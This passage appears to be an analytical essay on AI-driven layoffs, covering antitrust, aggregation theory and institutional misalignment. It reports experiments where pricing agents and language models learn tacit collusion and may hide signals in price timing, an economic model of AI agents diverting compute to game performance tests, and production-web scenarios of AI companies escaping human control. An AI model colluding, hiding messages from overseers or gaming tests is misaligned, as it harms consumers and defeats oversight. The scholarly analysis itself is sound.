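Every system maximises some utility function if we may choose any function we like. A decision-maker who liked the number 68 would fit the original case perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Such a function doesn't predict what the system will do, so no behaviour can contradict it.

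Their requirement that an agent be non-trivial removes some of these cases but not all. A river responds differently to rain once floods have reshaped its bed, so it could count as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The requirement is useful only if the utility function must also rule something out. Every goal in the table except the as-if objective predicted the wrong level of automation in the original case, and the as-if objective failed when the number of firms changed.

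### Markets without a single objective

Many games have no potential. Suppose a fashion house wants its coats to look different from a cheaper rival's, and the rival wants to copy them. Each can make red coats or blue ones. If the colours match, the fashion house gains by switching, and if they differ, the rival does. The two firms could cycle through the same colour combinations for ever. A potential would have to rise with every switch and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

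*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows how to measure how far such cases are from being potential games. Any game with a finite number of players and choices can be split into three parts. One part has a potential, one consists of circular incentives like those of the two fashion firms, and one affects payoffs without affecting anyone's incentives. The larger the circular part, the further the game is from having a potential. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same split to score how close a game is to a potential game. A game whose incentives are entirely circular scores zero.

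Even the layoff model loses its exact potential after a small change. A game like this one has an exact potential only if any two firms affect each other's incentives equally. The basic model meets this condition because neither firm affects the other's incentives at all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's version with more productive AI fails it when one firm has automated more than another. We could still construct a function whose maximum is the level that firms choose, but changes in that function would not match what each firm gains as it moves toward that level.

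Markets that change over time cause further difficulties. *What does a dynamic oligopoly maximize?* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2024) studies firms that extract a nonrenewable resource, such as oil, from a shared stock. If the firms are identical, a single fictitious owner can always reproduce what they do. An observer could therefore predict the market by imagining one owner, but that owner may need different preferences from the firms, and its stock may also have to run down differently from the real one.

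If the firms differ, there may not even be a single agent that behaves as they do. Rincón-Zapatero proves that when each of two firms also cares about how much the other extracts, some combinations of preferences lead to behaviour that no single agent would choose. In general, the less the firms' interests are aligned, the harder it is to find such an agent.

### When rational shoppers add up to an irrational one

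The layoff model treats customers simply, assuming that workers spend a fixed share of their income. There is little justification for going further and describing customers as a single "consumer" who wants less when AI replaces workers. In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every person in an economy is perfectly rational, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. It must satisfy a few basic conditions, such as that people's purchases match what they can afford, but it need not look like the demand of one rational person.

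A village of two people is enough to show how this happens. A baker owns 18 loaves and always wants four loaves with each bottle of wine. A winemaker owns 18 bottles and always wants four bottles with each loaf. Each sells what they own at the going price and uses the money to buy what they want.

| | Baker buys | Winemaker buys | Village buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A loaf costs $1, a bottle $2** | 12 loaves, 3 bottles | 4 loaves, 16 bottles | 16 loaves, 19 bottles |
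| **A loaf costs $2, a bottle $1** | 16 loaves, 4 bottles | 3 loaves, 12 bottles | 19 loaves, 16 bottles |

Bread has become more expensive, and the village wants more of it. At either set of prices, the village has $54 to spend and could have bought the other combination for $51. A person who did this would be inconsistent, since they would choose each combination when they could have had the other and kept $3. Yet the baker and the winemaker never change their tastes. The higher price of bread makes the baker richer and the winemaker poorer, and the baker likes bread more. (At these prices the village wants more of one good than it has, so the prices would not last, but the theorem is about how demand responds to any prices.)

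AI could have a similar effect. If it moves income from workers to the owners of AI companies, total spending on different goods will change even if nobody's tastes do. If spending on restaurant meals fell for this reason, an economist who modelled everyone as one consumer might conclude that the public had lost interest in them.

The theorem shows only that total demand may not behave like a single consumer's, even when every individual is rational. A single consumer may still be a good approximation if people have similar tastes and incomes, or if the distribution of income stays the same.

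In a 1992 article, the economist Alan Kirman added that a single fictitious consumer can be misleading even when its purchases match what people buy. It may prefer one situation to another when everyone it represents prefers the opposite. A government that tried to satisfy it would then make all of them worse off.

The layoff model's potential has the same defect. It is higher when firms automate 68 percent of their tasks than when they automate 35 percent, even though at 68 percent the firms earn less and their workers lose more income. Anyone who treated this as-if objective as the market's real goal would have to conclude that the market does better at 68 percent.

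## Telling independent cost-cutting from coordination

Firms do sometimes coordinate at their workers' expense. By 2007, Apple, Google and several other companies had agreed not to recruit one another's staff. That year Steve Jobs of Apple emailed Google's chief executive to complain that a Google recruiter was approaching Apple's engineers, and Google fired the recruiter. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit in which emails like this one were central evidence. For AI layoffs, the public evidence is mostly what companies say about themselves.

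### What companies say about their layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that employers cited AI for 54,836 of 1,206,374 cuts in 2025, or 4.5 percent. In the first eleven months of 2026 they cited it for 142,393 of 692,510, or 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The number of cuts attributed to AI more than doubled, and AI's share rose further because other cuts fell. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, had accounted for 293,753 cuts.

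The monthly figures vary widely, rising from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can cause such swings, and some cover several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons.

AI's share of layoffs is easy to overstate. Challenger counted 154,445 technology cuts in 2025, and AI's share would have been 36 percent even if every cut blamed on AI had been in technology. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, however, write that AI was a primary driver in more than half of over 100,000 technology layoffs that year.

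The best-known case is the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Jack Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better". He predicted that most companies would soon do the same, and said he would rather act now than be "forced into it reactively". He added that the shops and consumers Block serves would "feel the economic effects of this same shift". So Dorsey foresaw some wider effect, but he had little reason to want people to spend less, because Block earns money when they shop.

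There were other explanations for the cuts besides AI. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Dorsey also said Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged. The shares rose by nearly 18 percent the day after the announcement.

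### What a stated reason proves

A rise like that gives other companies a motive to blame layoffs on AI, whether or not AI is the reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls this "AI washing". According to Fortune (2026), he said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, while AI really is displacing other jobs, but that he did not know the proportions.

Nobody seems to know how much firms are saving with AI. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, described by People Managing People, 59 percent said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. Only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced any roles. Resume.org sells help with job applications, and managers who emphasise AI may also be using it. According to Tom's Hardware, over 600 of some 1,000 executives told Harvard Business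 Review in December 2025 that they had cut staff in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Those executives may have been sincere, but they had not yet made the savings they expected from AI.

Employers give different reasons to different audiences. More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in roughly the first year after the state began asking about automation, and none of them blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). AI may have played no part in those layoffs, or employers may have seen no benefit in telling a regulator that it had. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* describes a law signed in September 2026 that requires employers to disclose more when AI causes a mass layoff. Researchers will be able to compare the California notices with what the same companies tell investors.

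Suppose one of the twenty firms blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. An automation tax would not have saved those jobs, and the firm has misled its staff and perhaps its shareholders. But it still aimed to lower its costs, and its former staff still spend less. The false explanation is not evidence either way about whether the firm wanted spending to fall. Many companies giving the same explanation in the same year is not a sign of coordination either, since each can hope the explanation will raise its own share price.

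### When similar conduct is evidence of an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US federal antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, but not similar decisions that firms make separately.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but the Supreme Court threw out the case. Each was a former monopoly that could have preferred to keep to its own region even without an agreement. The Court ruled that parallel conduct is not enough, and that a complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

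Lawyers call such facts "plus factors". They include secret meetings, a shared motive to conspire, and conduct that would have been against a firm's interest if it had acted alone. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make rival cinemas charge higher prices. Each letter named all eight recipients. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the other seven, but if all eight complied, they could all earn more. They largely complied, and the Court accepted this as evidence of an agreement, even without proof that the distributors had discussed it.

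The same reasoning distinguishes a cartel from the layoffs. The two firms described earlier sell at a price of 10 minus their total output. When they compete, each produces 3.33 units and earns 11.1. To form a cartel, each would cut its output to 2.5 units. The table compares a firm's decision to make that cut with the decision of one of the twenty firms to switch to AI.

| | Change in a firm's profit if it acts alone | Change if all the firms do the same |
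|---|---|---|
| **Cutting output to the cartel's level** | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| **Switching to AI (millions of dollars)** | +9.3 | −4.0 |

A firm that cuts its output to 2.5 loses money unless its rival does too, so if both do it, a court has reason to ask what each expected of the other. In the layoff model, however, a firm that switches to AI gains whatever the others do. The firms also have no shared motive, because they all end up poorer. Under the legal test, the model therefore shows no sign of an agreement. It would be suspicious if all twenty firms kept their staff, since each would be giving up $9.3 million a year.

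A company can use a public statement to invite competitors to coordinate. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused U-Haul of using a call with investors to invite its competitor Budget to raise truck-rental prices. U-Haul settled without admitting to breaking the law. Dorsey's prediction about other companies was also public, but it only weakly resembles U-Haul's call. U-Haul's price increase would pay off only if Budget followed, whereas Block's savings do not depend on anyone else's layoffs. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that competition may push other firms to copy the first few that make such cuts. They could do so without agreeing to it with anyone.

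The test would miss a secret agreement to do what each firm would have done anyway. Employers might also automate independently but agree on something else, such as holding down wages. They can openly work together to defeat an automation tax, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally does not forbid joint lobbying. Minutes of such a campaign could show a common goal without showing that the firms broke any law.

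### Software that learns to keep prices high

Pricing software makes the legal test harder to apply, because programs can end up charging cartel prices without any person agreeing to it. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed this in a 2020 simulation. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation, usually picks the highest-scoring action, and sometimes tries another. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

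Calvano and colleagues measured results on a scale from 0 percent, the profit firms would make under competition, to 100 percent, the profit they would make as a monopoly. Two competing programs averaged about 85 percent, three averaged 64 percent, and four averaged 56 percent.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly the old level. This punishment usually made the original cut unprofitable. In the layoff model, by contrast, if workers recover more of their wages and fewer sales are lost, firms do nothing to push sales back down. The programs also earn more through high prices, whereas lost sales do not help a firm that automates. These differences make the harm that high prices do to customers more like an intended harm, though a table of scores probably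 does not intend anything.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour. At one price change a day, half a million rounds would take more than 1,300 years, although a company could first train its software in a simulated market. Language models do not need such training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4, then a leading model, set prices in a similar market. Each copy received past prices, sales and profits, and wrote notes to use later. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, testing each in 21 runs of 300 rounds.

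Both sets of instructions gave the model the goal of maximising long-run profit. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned collusion, but prices rose above the competitive level under both, and further under the first. Under the first set, the model's notes also showed more concern about starting a price war. A manager could easily write either set without meaning to overcharge anyone.

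Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

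Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that AI agents could also hide messages to one another in the pattern or timing of their prices. An investigator looking for emails would miss these messages. In a companion experiment, members of the same group had language models compete in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to sell. They tested six combinations of models, including pairs from different companies, under three sets of conditions, with 90 runs of each.

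Half of the runs ended in severe collusion when there were no rules against it. Adding a written ban to the models' instructions did not reliably help. When a separate system watched the market and penalised signs of coordination according to published rules, severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 percent). However, the researchers were testing their own proposal with their own scale of severity, and a real regulator would find it harder to detect collusion than a program that can see the whole simulated market. The failure of the written ban still matters for companies that plan to rely on one.

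Under American law, high prices that emerge without any agreement are generally legal. The Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high just by watching and responding to one another, is "not in itself unlawful". If two shops independently install programs like those in the experiments, prosecutors may have nothing to charge them with. An owner who discovers what the program is doing and leaves it running can no longer claim ignorance, but still hasn't made an agreement with the other shop.

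### RealPage

Prosecutors have a stronger case if competitors all send confidential information to the same supplier. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, and that RealPage used the data to recommend prices to all of them and pressed them to accept. According to the complaint, one RealPage executive said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing, and a landlord called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". RealPage denied wrongdoing and said its customers were free to reject its recommendations.

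In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. That figure depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software.

Landlords, including Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The company would stop using competitors' private data to calculate current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing.

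Using the same software is not enough to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from one company, and a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels. The guests no longer claimed on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with the rest. Each hotel was also free to ignore the software. The landlords' case was different because each landlord's private data could affect what its competitors charged.

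Some states have since made such cases easier to bring. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly do this as colluding, even if they have never spoken to one another. RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action, so a case is easier to start there than in federal court under *Twombly*.

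Neither law would apply to the twenty firms' layoffs, because the firms use AI to do work rather than to set prices. But a supplier of workforce-planning software could raise similar concerns if it collected competing employers' confidential hiring plans and used them to tell each employer how many people to employ or what to pay.

### Common owners

Large investment funds own shares in many competing companies, and some economists suspect that this weakens competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) studied American airline routes and estimated that common ownership had raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the evidence and concluded that ownership was not responsible. They attributed the correlation to the airlines' market shares, which were part of the formula that Azar and colleagues used to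 measure common ownership. The question remains disputed. Common ownership could weaken competition without any instruction from fund managers, because an airline's managers might compete less aggressively if they know that their main shareholders also own shares in its rivals.

If common ownership had the same effect on the twenty firms, it would reduce automation. A firm gains $9.3 million by switching and costs its rivals $13.3 million. A manager trying to please shareholders who own all twenty firms would refuse to switch if she counted each dollar her rivals lost as a loss of more than 70 cents to her own firm. Widespread layoffs would then suggest that common owners had little influence, or that they had other investments that gained from the layoffs.

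The AI supplier is one such investment. If all twenty firms switch, their combined profit falls by $80 million a year and the supplier takes in $200 million. A fund with the same percentage stake in the supplier and each of the twenty firms would gain overall if the supplier kept more than 40 cents of each dollar as profit. The fund would then have a financial reason to encourage the layoffs, and evidence that it had pressed managers to make them would refute the claim that nobody coordinated them. But it would have no reason to want the fall in spending, because its shares in the twenty firms would be worth more if spending did not fall.

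### The same supplier, the same advice

A supplier can coordinate its customers without any agreement among them if each customer's choice depends on what the others do. In the earlier example of coerced investment, the AI system cost $5 million a year more than it saved, and each firm would buy it only if it expected its rivals to. A salesman who told every firm that the others had already signed could get them all to buy a system that none of them wanted. Only the salesman would be aiming at the joint result. He would not need this pitch in the original case of the twenty firms.

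Competing firms may also consult the same AI model about whether to automate. Their choices will then be correlated, but shared advice does not by itself amount to coordination, just as a weather forecaster does not coordinate the people who read the same forecast and bring umbrellas.

Correlated choices can still be dangerous when the advice is wrong. Suppose that switching saves a firm only $0.5 million a year, less than the $0.7 million it loses in sales, and that an AI adviser has a one in ten chance of wrongly recommending the switch. If the twenty firms use separate advisers that make independent mistakes, an average of two firms switch, and spending falls by an average of $28 million. If they all use one adviser that gives them the same answer, the averages are the same, but there is a nine in ten chance that no firm switches and a one in ten chance that all twenty do, which reduces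 spending by $280 million. An observer would see twenty firms make the same unprofitable decision at once, which resembles the plus factor in *Interstate Circuit*, but the cause would be one shared error. A court would need to know what the firms had believed about their savings.

An auditor could test whether a shared model is coordinating its users by keeping one firm's figures the same, changing the information the model is given about the other nineteen, and seeing whether its advice to that firm changes. But a change might only mean that the model was predicting competitors' behaviour, as any good adviser would. The clearest sign of coordination would be advice that is bad for each firm alone but good for all of them together, which in the layoff case would be to keep the staff.

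## Whether institutions can be misaligned

Suppose investigators find no secret agreement, meddling supplier or faulty adviser behind the layoffs at the twenty firms. Each AI system does the work its firm bought it for, and total spending still falls by $280 million. Some AI researchers would say the AI systems are aligned but the market is misaligned. Others would reply that a market has no goals, so it cannot have the wrong ones. The two groups may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether "misaligned" can describe a market.

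### Two definitions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, which an AI system has if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. Only something that can try to do things can be misaligned in this sense. A firm might qualify, if firms are agents. The market of twenty firms probably does not, since its as-if objective changed when some of the firms merged.

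Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They apply this definition to economies and states as well as AI systems. A system can be aligned in this sense without trying to satisfy anyone. For example, a baker who cares only about money can satisfy a whole town if the bread is good and cheap. An AI system that does its best to settle insurance claims but gets half of them wrong has intent alignment, but it is poorly aligned under this definition because it satisfies hardly anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that they are not judging whether such systems are ethical or just.

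By their definition, an economy can be misaligned without intending anything, so the fall in spending could be a sign of misalignment even if it was nobody's goal. But someone has to decide whose wants count. The layoffs hurt the firms and their former staff but benefit the AI supplier and customers who keep their jobs. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

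It can also be hard to tell what people want from their behaviour. Someone may scroll through social media for hours without really wanting to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as lasting values. In its example, a person's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in the recommendation software, a count of daily users at the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. The software and the company can both hit their targets while the person grows lonelier. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they choose, but it acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

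### Why institutions need people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because these systems cannot run without people. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without intending to, because the systems depend on their work. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer has money from her own job. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour.

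AI could weaken both kinds of influence. If it does most of the work, less money goes to workers, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate the public and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policing the country with AI would have fewer such reasons. AI police would also be less likely than human officers to refuse an order.

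Nobody has to plan this, and Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen even if every AI system follows the goals it was given. In the milder version, people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, and humanity might die out.

This harm differs from the one in the layoff model. If AI companies bought enough from one another, or a central bank restored the $280 million, the twenty firms would lose no sales, but ordinary people's wants could still count for less than before.

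The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, makes the stronger claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free schooling and health care. Those two countries fit Kulveit and colleagues' milder argument better, because their citizens are fairly comfortable but have little political power. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. Institutions that people built while the state needed its citizens can therefore survive when it needs them less.

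Dependence also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. Work gives people influence only if they can refuse to do it, so laws and political rights were always part of the explanation for good treatment.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether laws could protect people once the economy no longer needed them. It accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by making a strong one lose from conflict, but argues that they last only while that loss is large compared with what the AI can produce. Laws that still bound AI systems after people had lost all their bargaining power would be enough, but people's safety would then depend on whether whoever enforced the laws was aligned with them.

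### Bob's business

Researchers often classify AI disasters as misuse, misalignment or accident. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and an accident as one that happened through error and that the people in power did not want.

Grace then describes a case that seems to be all three. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if purchases like this continue, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably buys the system without hesitating. Eventually the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful, which makes the future worthless.

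Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse. But the strange values that won were the AI systems' own, which sounds like misalignment. The developers and legislators who left the decision to people like Bob may also have done so by mistake, which sounds like an accident. Grace concludes that tracing such an outcome to any one party's values may not make sense, because both Bob's choice and the AI systems' goals were needed to produce it.

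However, "misuse" fits Bob less well than Grace suggests. He would presumably have taken both a thriving business and a good future if he could, so he foresaw the loss without wanting it. We can describe quite precisely what each party wanted. The difficulty comes from demanding a single label for an outcome with several causes.

The layoffs fit none of the three labels. No manager or AI system needs to want spending to fall, and no firm made an error. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) notes that researchers also speak of "structural risks", a category that suits the layoffs better. The paper itself defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. By that definition, each of the twenty firms can have full control of its AI system while none of them controls their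 combined profit.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tries to explain such outcomes without looking for a culprit. He describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up with the rest. To keep one person away from the restaurant, changing the whole group's plan can be easier than persuading that person to leave the group.

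His main example is a story about a "production web". Technology companies sell AI tools that can do most of a manager's job, and companies without them fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they can operate without anyone outside the web. People get cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

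Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. They all end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production, whoever supplies it. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, a feedback mechanism that keeps a process on course, but declines to call it an agent. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explains that "agent-agnostic" refers to outcomes better explained by roles and market structure than by the conduct of particular firms.

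The layoffs at the twenty firms are such a process. A firm that kept its staff would prevent only a twentieth of the fall in spending, and would still have a reason to catch up with the others. As with the walkers, redirecting the whole group is easier than redirecting one member. Paying a single firm to keep its staff would cost at least $9.3 million a year, while a tax on all twenty would stop every firm from switching to AI.

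### Would obedient AI systems have prevented it?

Christiano objected that the AI systems in the production web were already misaligned with their owners. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters left over from training, and in his scenario the shareholders end up with nothing. Christiano asked why that would happen if the AI systems were trying to serve the shareholders. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive could compete as hard as any other and then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and that it would warn the board if it saw a catastrophe coming.

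Critch replied by describing how the shareholders could lose out. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would not do this, but the boards fail to agree on a limit. Critch saw this mainly as a failure to bargain, because each AI system did what its board told it to. Christiano answered that an AI system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they really want.

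They would therefore look for different things in the companies' records:

| | Evidence for Christiano's reading | Evidence for Critch's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions by a single AI system** | It did things it could easily tell its owners would reject, such as hiding a danger or refusing to return their money | It warned its owners honestly and followed their instructions |
| **Decisions by the boards** | They gave up oversight because the AI systems had misled them | They knowingly gave up oversight because their rivals had |
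| **The same story with AI systems that faithfully serve their owners** | Owners keep their wealth and can use it to protect themselves | Companies still give up human control, one step at a time |

The last row matters most because only the AI systems change in it, while the competition stays the same. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody has run a whole economy on faithful AI systems.

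They also disagreed about how much ground a company loses to competitors by spending money on people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income and one careful owner reinvests 95 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the careful owner's share would have fallen by about half. If everyone earns the same rate of return, it falls by a little under a third. Either loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping humanity alive over such a long period. Critch feared that companies that aimed only to grow would gain a larger advantage early on, and that others would copy them.

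In the layoff model, owners lose even if every AI system serves them faithfully, which answers part of Christiano's question. An honest AI adviser at any of the twenty firms would recommend the switch and be right about that firm's profits. But the model does not refute Christiano, who agreed that aligned AI systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. The owners in the model lose $4 million a year and keep the power to vote for a tax. Critch's extinction scenario requires them to keep giving up control after honest advisers have told them where it leads. Governments that would act to prevent extinction may be much slower to act on a gradual fall in spending, so his idea is more convincing for harms that are spread thinly and never become an emergency.

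### AI systems that cheat and markets that restrain them

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models almost the reverse of the layoffs. Its AI agents do not do what their owners want, and market prices partly restrain them.

Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent can use for productive work or divert to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without writing the software that the owner wanted. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. When agents throughout the economy divert more capacity, less of it goes to productive work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of productive work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop diverting capacity, partly at workers' expense.

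A second effect works in the opposite direction. Diversion raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a real case of AI agents harming a company other than their own. In the model, a disaster destroys profits but doesn't change the agents' scores. As the risk rises, an agent gains less from productive work and diverts more.

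In one illustration, where a disaster would destroy 99 percent of output, the two effects balance when agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. By Pinter's formulas, the chance of disaster is about 14 percent at the lowest level and 99 percent at the highest. People can expect to consume a little over 85 percent of what they would have had without diversion at the lowest level, and 1.5 percent at the highest. The agents have the same goals in both cases and differ only in how much diversion they expect from the others.

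Pinter also shows that an agent with a misaligned goal might not act on it. In the illustration, the agents give their scores a weight of 0.023. If the weight were 0.020 or less, no agent would gain by diverting anything as long as the others diverted nothing.

The layoff model and Pinter's model can go into one table that applies intent alignment to the AI systems and Kulveit and colleagues' definition to the institutions.

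| | The market mostly gives people what they want | The market does not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems try to do what their owners want** | Layoff model, if displaced workers recover all their income | Layoff model, with twenty firms and 30 percent of lost wages recovered |
| **AI systems do not** | Pinter's model with 3 percent diversion | Pinter's model with 87 percent diversion; the production web, as Christiano reads it |

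The lower-left cell slightly overstates how well the market does. In Pinter's one-sector economy, investors can still build too much AI capacity, because each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else. With two sectors, investors may build too little in one of them. Pinter asked leading language models for realistic parameter values, and their central estimates put the economy in this cell, with little diversion. This is weak evidence, because it relies on AI systems to judge how far AI systems can be trusted.

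The cases in the table need different remedies. If Pinter's agents stopped caring about their scores, they would have no reason to divert anything. In the layoff model, the AI systems already do what their owners want, so making them more obedient would not save any jobs. It could make matters worse if owners then trusted the systems more and automated faster. The table also omits interactions between AI systems, which experiments with groups of AI agents suggest can matter a great deal.

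### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues offer a forecast as well as a definition, and in *Why do we need social singularity?* the philosopher Jedlička (2026) attacks the forecast. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios like theirs treat technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the harm worse but none that limits it, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

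People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as depositors do in a bank run. Fear of AI could likewise lead to mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before AI could do most jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold in AI development. Countries might take different paths afterwards, and some could reverse course.

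This makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, and proposals for automation taxes and layoff reports show that resistance has begun. But Jedlička overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, votes and revolutions and argue that AI would make each less effective. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since workers who organise while firms still need them have more power than workers who wait. Even if Jedlička is right, the outcome may not be good, because a violent backlash could also do great damage.

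None of this counts against the definition. If voters forced a government to become more responsive, Kulveit and colleagues could say its alignment had improved.

### What the new word adds

A definition of misalignment that fits any government, market or AI system may be too broad. If a central bank misreads its data and causes a recession, it has failed to give people what they want, but calling it misaligned doesn't explain the mistake. Edelman and colleagues worry that "sociotechnical alignment", which covers AI together with its social setting, could become an "umbrella term" that gives little guidance to developers or policymakers. The term "institutional misalignment" is more useful if it is reserved for a persistent gap between what an institution produces and what the people it is supposed to serve want. The central bank's error would then count only if the bank kept repeating it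 and nothing made it learn from the mistake.

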